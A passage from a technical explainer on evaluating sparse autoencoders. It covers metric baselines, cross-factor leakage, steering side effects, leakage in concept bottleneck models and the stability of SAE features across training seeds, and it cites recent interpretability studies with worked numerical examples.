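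Tighter limits give better evidence. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, training controls a component of at most 0.31, yet the editing score was still 0.68. With completely fixed directions, it was about 0.56. A good editing score therefore doesn't require large changes in direction, but it does seem to require some learning. The result supports the researchers' narrower conclusion that good scores on these metrics don't prove an SAE has found the right features, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing.

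### Validate the metric, then add a baseline

These studies suggest testing a metric on planted features before using it on real data. The test includes a perfect dictionary and some damaged ones, to check that better recovery gives a higher score. Both kinds were useful in Chanin's audit, where the perfect dictionary exposed the fault in SCR and the shuffled one showed which metrics don't depend on the directions.

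On the real model, the researcher then runs the metric several times to measure its noise, and trains random baselines on the same data. At least one baseline should randomise the part of the SAE that the metric depends on. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines, with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap for each metric separately. In Chanin's shortened test, sae-probes passes easily, as the trained SAE beat the random one by 0.136 and the standard deviations were at most 0.003.

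A metric that passes every step may still fail on a language model, because tests on planted features reveal only the problems that the artificial data contain. SynthSAEBench has no words, so it could not have shown that a unit in a random network can receive a good explanation by responding to a single word. Its labels are also exact, whereas human labels contain errors and may not match the features the network uses. The good result for sparse probing on planted features therefore supports the procedure, but not any particular set of human labels.

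## How much leakage between factors can a claim bear?

Even a good method usually leaves units that respond a little to factors other than their own. A unit for position, for example, might also rise slightly when the shape grows. Cross-factor leakage is the response of a unit assigned to one factor to a change in another factor while the first stays fixed. To put a number on it, we can measure both factors in standard deviations and divide the unit's change when the other factor moves by one step by its change when its own factor does. For a unit

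u = z₁ + e·z₂,

the leakage is e. It is 0 for a pure unit, and 1 for the unit in the first section that mixes position and size equally. For a unit that is either on or off, the leakage is the change in how often it fires when the other factor changes.

### Leakage and correlation

A unit that perfectly tracks one factor will also predict any factor correlated with it. For example, if large shapes tend to sit on the right, a unit that fires on every large shape and nothing else will predict position to some degree.

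| | Pictures | Pictures on which the unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| Large, right | 400 | 400 |
| Large, left | 100 | 100 |
| Small, right | 100 | 0 |
| Small, left | 400 | 0 |

The unit fires on 80 per cent of the shapes on the right and only 20 per cent of those on the left, but it has no leakage, because moving a shape without changing its size would never switch the unit on or off.

Balancing the sample is one way to show this. With 100 pictures of each kind, the unit fires on half of the shapes on each side. But balancing discards 600 of the 1,000 pictures, and if a combination is rare, too few pictures may remain to test.

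Conditioning uses all the data. Among large shapes the unit always fires, and among small shapes it never does, whichever side they are on. The equivalent for continuous factors is a linear regression of the unit on both factors, which recovers e whatever the correlation ρ between them. However, the correlation increases the uncertainty in e by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, a researcher needs about five times as many examples as with independent factors to estimate e with the same precision.

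Conditioning also requires a good measurement of the unit's own factor. If the only label is "large" or "small", and the largest shapes are furthest to the right, a unit that measures size exactly will still predict position among the large shapes. It will appear to leak because size still varies among shapes with the same label.

Intervention avoids both problems. The researcher redraws the same picture with the shape in a new place, or rewrites a sentence from the past tense to the present, and checks whether the unit changes. This works even when two factors always occur together in the data, as long as someone can produce an example where they don't.

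Researchers also intervene on the unit itself, which is called steering. Changing the input shows what a unit responds to, while steering shows how the unit affects the rest of the network, and the results can differ.

### From a score to an amount of leakage

When the two factors are independent and each has a variance of 1, the unit u = z₁ + e·z₂ has a variance of 1 + e², and its correlation with z₁ is

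r = 1/√(1 + e²), so e = √(1/r² − 1).

If every unit in a representation has this form with the same e, r is also the MCC, the average correlation between factors and their matched units. An MCC of 0.95 then allows leakage of about 0.33. If two shapes had the same position but sizes three standard deviations apart, the position unit's readings for them would differ by about one standard deviation of position.

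The last column of the next table gives the chance that the unit puts two random examples in the wrong order. Assuming Gaussian factors, this chance is arccos(r)/π.

| Correlation with own factor | Leakage e | Share of the unit's variance due to the other factor | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 19% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 36% | 20% |
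| 0.71 | 1.00 | 50% | 25% |

For independent factors, these values of e are upper limits on leakage, because noise in the unit or a curved response to its own factor would also lower the correlation. The same limit applies to the combined leakage from all other factors. If ten other factors leak equally into a unit with a correlation of 0.95, each contributes only about 0.10.

The limit applies to a single unit, but MCC is an average. If nine of ten factors have perfect units and the tenth factor's unit has a correlation of 0.5, the MCC is 0.95. Yet the tenth unit can have leakage of 1.73, which would mean it responds more strongly to the wrong factor than to its own.

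An MCC score limits leakage even less when the factors are correlated. Under the formula that Joshi and colleagues derived for mixed units, an MCC of 0.95 allows leakage of 0.33 between independent factors, 0.47 between factors with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.98 between factors with a correlation of 0.8. With leakage of 0.98, a unit responds almost equally to both factors. A researcher should therefore convert a score into leakage only if the test examples were balanced, and otherwise estimate the leakage e by regression.

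### Rare concepts

A unit for a rare concept can score very well on a balanced test and still be wrong most of the time it fires. Suppose a concept occurs in 0.5 per cent of inputs, and a unit fires on 98 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 inputs, the unit would fire on 490 that contain the concept and 995 that don't, so about two-thirds of its firings would be wrong.

| | Unit fires | Unit is silent | Total |
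|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Concept absent | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,485 | 98,515 | 100,000 |

Only 490 of the unit's 1,485 firings on natural inputs are correct, or 33 per cent. On a test set in which half the examples contain the concept, 99 per cent would be correct. The unit's correlation with the concept would be 0.97 on that test set, but it is 0.57 on natural inputs.

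Balanced samples are therefore the right way to measure leakage, but they should not be used to estimate how often a firing is correct. For 90 per cent of firings to be correct at the concept's natural rate, the unit could fire on only about one in 1,800 of the inputs without the concept. Even with no false firings, a researcher would need to test about 5,500 inputs without the concept to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below that level.

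The 995 false firings are leakage only if some other factor causes them. For example, if a unit for French text also fires on Italian, translating a German text into Italian will turn the unit on. If the false firings have no common theme, the unit is noisy. The strength of the false firings also matters. If they are weak, a higher threshold will remove most of them, and a researcher who reads only the strongest examples may never notice them.

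### Sentences with four known concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tested both what units respond to and what changing them does. The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations.

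In some versions of the training data, positive sentiment and the science domain occurred together more often, with correlations of up to 1. The two concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a unit that predicted both sentiment and domain on those sentences must have mixed them.

Most units responded to only one concept on this test, so DCI disentanglement was high for every type of SAE, even when the training data had strong correlations. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many units. For most of the SAEs, giving a classifier more than about ten units helped little. Linear probes trained with labels matched the concepts better than any SAE did, up to a training correlation of about 0.9.

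From these results, the researchers expected steering to be selective. They thought that if it failed, it would have too little effect on the intended concept. To test this, for each concept value, such as "science", they took the unit that correlated best with it and set that unit to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of every concept value.

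Steering raised the intended value, but it often moved several other concepts too. The researchers summarised this with two ratios. Selectivity divides a unit's effect on its own concept's value by the sum of its effects on the other concepts' values. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the effects that the other concepts' units have on that value. The next table gives the averages for SAEs trained with a weak (0.1) and a strong (0.9) correlation between science and positive sentiment. Sparse shift SAEs learn from the differences in activations between paired sentences.

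| SAE and training correlation | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| TopK, 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| TopK, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift, 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

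These ratios have no upper limit, and the best single unit had a selectivity of 1.29. They can make a unit seem less selective than it is, because the denominator adds up the effects on seven to nine other values. A unit that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. A unit with a selectivity of 0.29 moves each of the other values, on average, by 38 to 49 per cent as much as its own, and one with 0.84 moves them by 13 to 17 per cent. Most of these units therefore affect their own value more than the others on average, but they also have large side effects. A stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently make the side effects worse.

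When the researchers steered two units at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. This is unsurprising for the sparse shift SAEs, because they and the linear probes used the same layer, where effects should add up automatically. For the others, it shows that interactions between units don't explain the side effects. Effects that add up can still be unselective. If one unit moves science by 1 and sentiment by 0.4, and another moves them by 0.3 and 1, steering both moves science by 1.3 and sentiment by 1.4 without any interaction.

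### Why do clean units have side effects?

DCI, like the probing scores in the previous section, depends only on the encoder, whereas steering adds the decoder direction to the activation. A unit can have an encoder that doesn't respond to sentiment at all and a decoder direction with a component that later layers process as sentiment.

The side effects might also have come from choosing the wrong units, since earlier work had found that the units that detect a concept are mostly different from those that control it in the output. The researchers therefore repeated the test with units chosen by their estimated influence on the final probes. The effects grew, but selectivity fell slightly.

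Some side effects could be consequences of the concept itself. Scientific writing often uses the passive, so a model steered to write about science might reasonably use more passive sentences. In the resistor example, changing the temperature ought to change the resistance. A fair comparison would change the concept in the input and measure which other concepts change. The probes give some evidence that steering has side effects beyond those of a natural change in the concept. On ordinary sentences, a probe for one concept predicted the others no better than chance, so real changes of domain did not change the sentiment probe's output much on average.

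The intervention, at five times the highest activation, was also far outside the network's normal range, where the probes may be less reliable. Roughly half of the ReLU SAEs' units were active on each input, so these SAEs were hardly sparse. That can't fully explain the low selectivity, since the sparse shift SAE on Pythia had low selectivity too, with about 99 per cent of its units inactive. The results show that clean responses don't guarantee clean edits, but the study covers only four concepts in formulaic sentences, so its figures aren't estimates of how often edits fail in practice.

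Side effects also vary from unit to unit. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 units in each of four language models by adding a fixed amount of the unit's direction to the activation. Duan measured stability, defined as the average cosine between the effect on the model's output in each context and the average effect over all contexts. Duan also measured the number of units in a later layer that changed by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

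Duan found that properties known before steering, such as how many other directions lie close to a unit's direction, partly predict how stable the effects of steering are and how many side effects it has. Choosing units by these properties gave more stable effects and fewer side effects in GPT-2-small, but only more stable effects in Pythia-70M and only fewer side effects in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, the benefit was partial and limited to side effects. The best predictor also differed between models, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another. The count of changed units also includes intended consequences, such as a later unit for France activating when a unit for Paris is steered.

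A single average can hide failures in particular contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews evidence that the effect of steering can vary with the prompt and can sometimes be the opposite of the one intended.

### Leakage when people choose the concepts

Researchers have studied leakage closely in concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict concepts that people have named and labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wings. They then use only these concepts to predict the answer, such as the bird's species. A user can read the concepts as an explanation and correct any that are wrong.

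The concept units often output probabilities instead of a yes or no, and the exact values can carry other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a unit for "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, because this helps the network predict that the person is male. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), networks reached high accuracy even when the concepts were uninformative about the answer.

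An early test for leakage used the area under the ROC curve. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports values above 0.6 between units and the concepts that belong to other units, and argues that pure units would score about 0.5. The 0.5 figure holds only if the concepts are independent. For example, the perfect unit for size in the table of 1,000 pictures would score 0.8 for position.

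Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, correct for this by subtracting the information that the true concepts share. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ is the network's prediction of it and y is the answer. The score is positive if the prediction carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. A similar score, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares the information that two predictions share with the information that the two true concepts share.

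Leakage and error can cancel out in a difference like this. Suppose two yes-or-no concepts, each true half of the time, agree on 80 per cent of examples. A unit for one of them copies its own concept 75 per cent of the time, copies the other concept 15 per cent of the time and guesses at random otherwise. It then agrees with the other concept on 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 80 per cent of examples, just as the true concept does. If the other unit is perfect, the ICL score is zero despite the leakage.

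*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how much information the predicted probabilities add about the answer once the true concepts are known. This avoids the cancellation, but may count real differences of degree as leakage when the labels are only yes or no. Information is also hard to estimate. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to calculate it.

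High accuracy does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on 3D Shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the answer perfectly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. One network matched the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The second network's answers had depended on extra information in its concept units, and inserting the true values erased that information.

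Across eight datasets, the correlation between this shortfall and the CTL score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is a useful but imprecise warning. A low score can also be meaningless. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for the leakiest of four designs and 0.002 for the cleanest. The cleanest design predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in its concept units would not have helped its predictions.

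### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. People can rarely list every concept a task needs. If the list for classifying animals leaves out scales, a network that uses only the listed concepts will recognise reptiles poorly. To be accurate, the network needs information beyond those concepts, which leakage can provide.

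Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the representation preserves the useful information that the listed concepts leave out, and if each concept has its own component that a user can change separately from that extra information. To encourage this, training also penalizes wrong answers given after the correct concepts have been inserted.

One experiment used photographs of birds with only 22 labelled concepts. A network with 500 additional unlabelled units identified the species with 73 per cent accuracy, against 48 per cent for a network with no leakage. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. On average, they shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs for each species, while two leak-free networks trained with different seeds shared 4.5. Without the added penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

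In this network, the 500 additional units could hold the extra information, so the 22 concept units could be fairly pure. The result therefore supports allowing unlabelled information elsewhere in the network more than it supports mixed units. The same penalty also made networks without separate units respond well to corrections, but this doesn't show what a unit means. Parisini and colleagues note that in some designs, networks with more leakage respond better to them.

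In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a network recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Whether the cancer has spread also matters, but it isn't one of those concepts, so the network encodes it in the unit for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that unit may unknowingly change the information about spread and get a recommendation that makes no medical sense. Espinosa Zarlenga's second condition rules out this kind of leakage, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Their main disagreement is about whether a network is still interpretable if part of its reasoning has no label.

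### How much leakage each kind of claim can bear

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from showing that the activations contain the feature to explaining how the network computes with it. A probe can support only the lower levels, because the higher ones require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. The acceptable amount of leakage also depends on the claim, but a higher level doesn't always allow less of it.

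**The information is present.** This claim can bear any amount of leakage, as long as the units together determine the factor. For example, two units that each mix position and size equally can still determine position exactly when used together. But if position and size are correlated in the data, a probe for position may be relying on size, so it should still predict position among shapes of the same size.

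*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes between a representation that is sufficient, because it keeps all the information about a factor, and one that is also minimal, because it contains nothing else. The claim that a unit means X requires sufficiency and something close to minimality, while the claim that X is present requires only sufficiency.

How closely a unit must match a factor depends on how someone will use the unit. Suppose a reading of position may shift by at most half a standard deviation when size is within two standard deviations of its average. Leakage from size can then be at most 0.25. If the factors are independent, a correlation of 0.97 between the unit and position guarantees this. For a rare concept, the rate of false firings matters more. The unit in the example with 100,000 inputs could usefully pick out texts for a person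 to check, but the label "this unit means French" would mislead anyone who relied on a single firing.

**Changing the unit changes only X.** This claim needs its own test because, as the steering results show, low leakage in the unit's responses is not enough to support it. The tolerable side effect depends on the size of the intended change. Raising the probability of "science" from 50 to 95 per cent takes about 3 units of log-odds. If another value that also starts at 50 per cent moves 40 per cent as much in log-odds, its probability rises to 77 per cent. If it moves 15 per cent as much, its probability rises to 61 per cent. Keeping it below 55 per cent requires a side effect of less than 7 per cent of the intended effect. The researcher should check each of the other concepts separately and in many contexts, because an average over concepts could hide one large side effect. No test can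 cover every concept, so the claim should name the ones tested.

**X is absent.** This claim could be about one input or the whole network. For one input, a silent unit can be strong evidence that the concept is absent. In the rare-concept example, only 10 of the 98,515 inputs that left the unit silent contained the concept, or about one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 of all inputs. Missed cases weaken this claim much more than false firings do.

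A claim that a network contains no information about X can bear the least leakage, because small leaks add up. Suppose that 100 units each represent a different independent factor, with leakage of 0.1 from X. Each unit's correlation with X is only about 0.1, but the best weighted sum of all 100 has a correlation of 0.71, and with 1,000 such units it would be 0.95. Anyone who claims to have removed information about, say, a person's sex from a representation therefore has to test all the units together. Finding no single unit for X shows little, because the concepts in *From Isolation to Entanglement* were each spread over about ten units. Even a probe that fails on the full activation rules out only the kinds of encoding it could have read. It helps to plant a weak signal of known strength and confirm that the probe detects it.

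### For and against a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold, such as an MCC of 0.95, stops researchers from deciding what counts as acceptable after they have seen their results. It also lets readers compare studies without redoing the calculations, which few users of a published dictionary could do because most lack the labels needed to measure leakage.

The same MCC can reflect very different amounts of leakage, depending on how correlated the factors are and how evenly the leakage is spread over the units. A threshold on each unit's leakage would solve those problems, but it would still ignore how rare the concept is, how small leaks could add up, and how much harm a mistake would do. A strict limit can also favor the wrong design. The model with the least leakage in *Measuring What Matters* would pass easily, even though its answers don't depend on its concepts.

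Parisini and colleagues compare models rather than set an absolute limit on leakage. They count one model as leakier than another if its CTL and ICL scores are both reliably higher, or if one score is higher and the other is about the same. This works for choosing between two models, but the less leaky one may still leak too much for its intended use.

Most of the advantages of a fixed threshold come from setting it before the test, and it can differ between studies. Before testing, a researcher can state the claim and work out the largest leakage or side effect it can bear, then report the measured value with its uncertainty afterward. Readers with a different use in mind can compare that value with their own limit.

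## What does it mean when the result changes with the seed?

Leakage, like most of the scores so far, describes the units of a single training run. If a researcher retrains the same SAE with another seed, a unit that seemed to mean "this text is French" may change direction, split in two or disappear. We need to know whether the representation really changed before deciding how this affects the claim.

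### Three reasons why two results differ

The least important difference between seeds is the order of the units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Unit 1,817 in one and unit 66 in the other both fire on adverbs such as "often", and their weights have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Because the order is arbitrary, a researcher who matched units by number would find disagreement almost everywhere.

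A score can also change because the evaluation used different examples, even if the SAE stayed the same. A unit that fires on 0.18 per cent of tokens will fire 1.8 times on average in a sample of 1,000 tokens, and in about one sample in six it won't fire at all. Chanin's audit measured similar noise by scoring one fixed SAE several times.

Differences between seeds come from training only if they remain after matching the units and accounting for variation between samples. These differences can be large, as the 12,000-model study found for VAEs. A researcher can isolate them by scoring each trained SAE on several samples. If one SAE's scores vary as much between samples as scores vary between SAEs, there is no evidence that the seed matters.

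The seed used to train the underlying network can also affect an SAE's results. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied networks that solve differential equations. For each of six equations, they trained three networks and then three SAEs on each network, 54 SAEs in total. This design lets researchers test a claim about one network by retraining the SAE, and a claim about networks of that kind by retraining the network. The language-model studies below changed only the SAE's seed.

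### How to match units between runs

Researchers usually match the units of two SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, as they do when matching learned units with planted features. Allowing two units to share a partner rarely makes much difference here either. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both allowing and forbidding shared partners and got nearly identical sets of matched units.

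Most studies count a pair as the same unit if the cosine is at least 0.7, which almost never happens by chance. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, a random direction's best match among 16,384 others would have a cosine of about 0.14. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by rotating one of two dictionaries at random, and no pair reached 0.7.

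But 0.7 is a loose definition of "the same". It allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between matched units, so two units from different runs can both match the same unit in a third run and still be perpendicular to each other. Lim and colleagues therefore checked when the units fire. The median correlation between activations was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-best match. In that setting at least, the threshold picked out units that have the same function.

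Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule, which requires the encoder and decoder directions to match the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that 48 per cent of units in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7 per cent passed the strict rule. The dictionaries contained similar directions, but the encoders used different weights to detect them.

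### How much agreement have researchers found?

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 units, shared only 30 per cent of their units. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,768 units shared 42 per cent.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different measure. They computed the MCC from cosine similarities, as in the tests with planted directions, but compared the dictionaries of two runs instead of comparing a learned dictionary with the true one. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored up to 0.80 in a search for the settings that gave the most agreement between runs, so an SAE with settings chosen for another reason would probably score lower.

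Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. For each unit in one of them, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a match. This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75. About 52 per cent of the units were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

| Study | Network | Units in the SAE | Measure | Result |
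|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | encoder and decoder match | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder match | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder match, average over 95 runs | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |

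If two thirds of the units had a perfect partner and the rest had partners with a cosine of 0.4, the MCC would be 0.80. An average cosine of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the units match. Song and colleagues' figures look rather similar, with about 83 per cent of their pairs having a cosine above 0.58 and the others ranging down to 0.07.

The size of the dictionary explains part of the remaining gap. When Peng and colleagues retrained some of their SAEs with new seeds, the share of units with a match in the second run was 91.8 per cent for dictionaries of 512 units, 87.0 per cent for 4,096 and 54.5 per cent for 32,768. The largest SAE also had twice as many active units, which may account for some of the last drop. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, which fits the falling share. But the number of matched units in Peng and colleagues' data rose from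 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, along with the number that differed from run to run.

Stability also depends on sparsity and training time. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, 64 per cent of the units were stable when 64 could be active at once, but only 3 per cent were stable when 256 could be. With the limit at 256, most units almost never fired, but even among the rest, only about 16 per cent were stable. Longer training makes more units stable, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

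*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that reproducibility can lag far behind other scores. After 5 million tokens, one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B had reconstruction and single-unit probing scores close to those of a reference trained on 500 million, but only 2 per cent of the units strictly matched the reference. That share rose to 29 per cent after 50 million tokens.

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most stable across seeds. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement with TopK, but two other studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, found higher agreement with a sparsity penalty. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison at similar sparsity, 81 per cent of the units were stable with a penalty and 52 per cent with TopK, but the TopK SAE explained more of the variance (0.89 against 0.83). In Song and colleagues' study, many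 units in the penalised SAEs hardly ever fired, which lowered the average agreement for those SAEs. That may explain why their result differs, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Which units come back?

Units differ sharply in how often they reappear, which the averages don't show. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the units occurred in just one. If every unit had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in any other run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight other runs. So some units must reappear in almost every run and others in almost none, as Gerasimov and colleagues later found on GPT-2.

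Units that fire often tend to be more stable. In Song and colleagues' data, the average cosine between matched units rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. But frequency predicts stability only weakly once the near-silent units are excluded. When Lim and colleagues left out units with fewer than 100 firings and used frequency to predict which of the rest were stable, the AUROC was 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing.

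A better predictor was how crowded a unit's neighbourhood is, measured by its average cosine with the ten nearest units in the same SAE. This gave an AUROC of 0.82, and six such statistics together gave 0.87. Units in crowded neighbourhoods were more stable. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run represents with many units. They had expected isolated directions to be the stable ones, because every run would have to find them.

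Stable and unstable units also differ in what they respond to. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain each unit. Among the units with good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the explanations for unstable units and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. A typical unstable unit fires on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on the phrase "no longer".

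### Unstable units and the space they span

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable units matter by switching off N random stable units in one test and 4N random unstable units in another. They switched off more unstable units because those fire less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for stable units). At these rates, the unstable test removes about 1.6 times as many firings. Even so, switching off the unstable units barely changed the SAE's reconstruction, and it changed GPT-2's next-word predictions only modestly when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Switching off the stable units damaged both far more.

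Random draws of unstable units show what is typical but can miss a few exceptional ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the 50 most important units of an SAE on GPT-2 and finds that 47 of them do not recur across runs. It attributes this to activations so large that one direction dominates the variance. Reconstruction error gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so units partly aligned with this one look important, but each run divides it among its units differently. The paper proposes removing this direction before training and adding it back afterwards. Until someone repeats the masking test that way, we can safely say that most unstable units matter little, but we can't say the same of those ranked most important.

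Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether the unstable units of different runs have anything in common. They found the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable units and measured how much of another SAE's unstable units lay within that space. It captured almost as much of them as the space computed from that second SAE's own unstable units. The individual units differed between runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activations.

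This shared part is fairly large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768 (59 to 65 per cent), compared with about 80 per cent for the stable units. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59 per cent of any direction's squared length on average, so overlap between runs is meaningful only if it exceeds that. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from their sizes, since about 1,600 unstable units will cover a space less evenly than about 8,500 stable ones.

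A synthetic model shows how a space can be reproducible when its units are not. The model had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The units for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the runs agreed on the space far better than chance. As with the pentagon in the first section, a point in the plane can be written as a sum of two directions in many ways, so different sets of directions can fit the data equally well.

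But different choices of direction within the plane can't be the whole explanation. With a threshold of 0.7, four evenly spaced units in a plane would match every direction in it, so runs that put several well-spread units there would agree nearly all the time. The low rate suggests that many of the learned units pointed partly out of the plane, or that some runs put very few units in it. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, different choices of direction could be the whole explanation, because there is room for two sets of directions that do not match at all. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable unit in a real SAE arises this way.

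This finding means that some claims about unstable units can still hold. Suppose one run has units for words that begin with "Tro" and "wr", and another has units for other fragments. A researcher could still claim that this part of the activations carries information about spelling, and could test that by removing the subspace found in one run and measuring what the network can no longer do. If removing the subspace from another run gives the same result, the claim doesn't depend on the seed. The finding doesn't support the claim that the network has a feature for words that begin with "Tro".

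Some claims about a single direction don't depend on the seed. If adding a direction to the activations makes the network write about France, it will do so whether or not an SAE trained with a different seed finds that direction. The seed matters for claims that the direction is one of the network's own units, or that the dictionary is complete.

### Runs can agree on a wrong answer

Principal component analysis (PCA) can mix factors in the same way on every run, and retraining then won't reveal the fault. Suppose position and size each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The direction of greatest variance is (position + size)/√2, with a variance of 1.5. The second is (position − size)/√2, with a variance of 0.5. Given enough data, every run returns these two components, so the MCC between runs is 1. But both components mix position and size equally, so their MCC with the true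 factors is 0.68.

SAEs can share a bias in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together, so every run may learn the same merged unit. The blended parent and child unit from the section on planted features is another example.

Song and colleagues propose the MCC between runs as a stand-in for the MCC with the truth, and they tested this on planted features. With 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time and one SAE unit per feature, both scores rose together during training and ended at about 0.97 for TopK. A standard SAE scored 0.63 against the truth, close to the 0.6 or so that random directions would get in eight dimensions. The test shows that agreement between runs can track recovery of the true features, but the features occurred independently, so nothing in the data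 would lead every run to the same mixed unit. A test with correlated features could have shown whether the MCC between runs can be high when the MCC with the truth is low.

Runs may also agree because they began in the same place. Archetypal SAEs, which build their dictionary from typical data points, had seemed unusually stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) changed only the initialization of an ordinary TopK SAE, giving it the same fixed starting directions. On an image model, the TopK SAE's instability score fell from 0.43 to 0.07, whereas the full archetypal method scored 0.24. The agreement came from the starting point, which had nothing to do with what the network represents. Paulo and Belrose give a similar warning about Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. Its makers used one seed for all the SAEs, so matches between them may partly reflect that seed.

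A method can also raise the share of matching units by discarding those that don't match. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, the share of living units that strictly matched across three runs rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But in one setting the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 units alive, so the number of matching units rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller proportional increase than the rise in their share.

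Changing the data is a harder test than changing the seed. If position varied more widely in a second dataset, PCA's first direction would turn towards position, so the two results would no longer agree. In Peng and colleagues' tests on different collections of text, SAE directions matched much more often than PCA directions. A mixed unit can still pass this test if the same factors are correlated in both datasets.

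### Runs can disagree without being wrong

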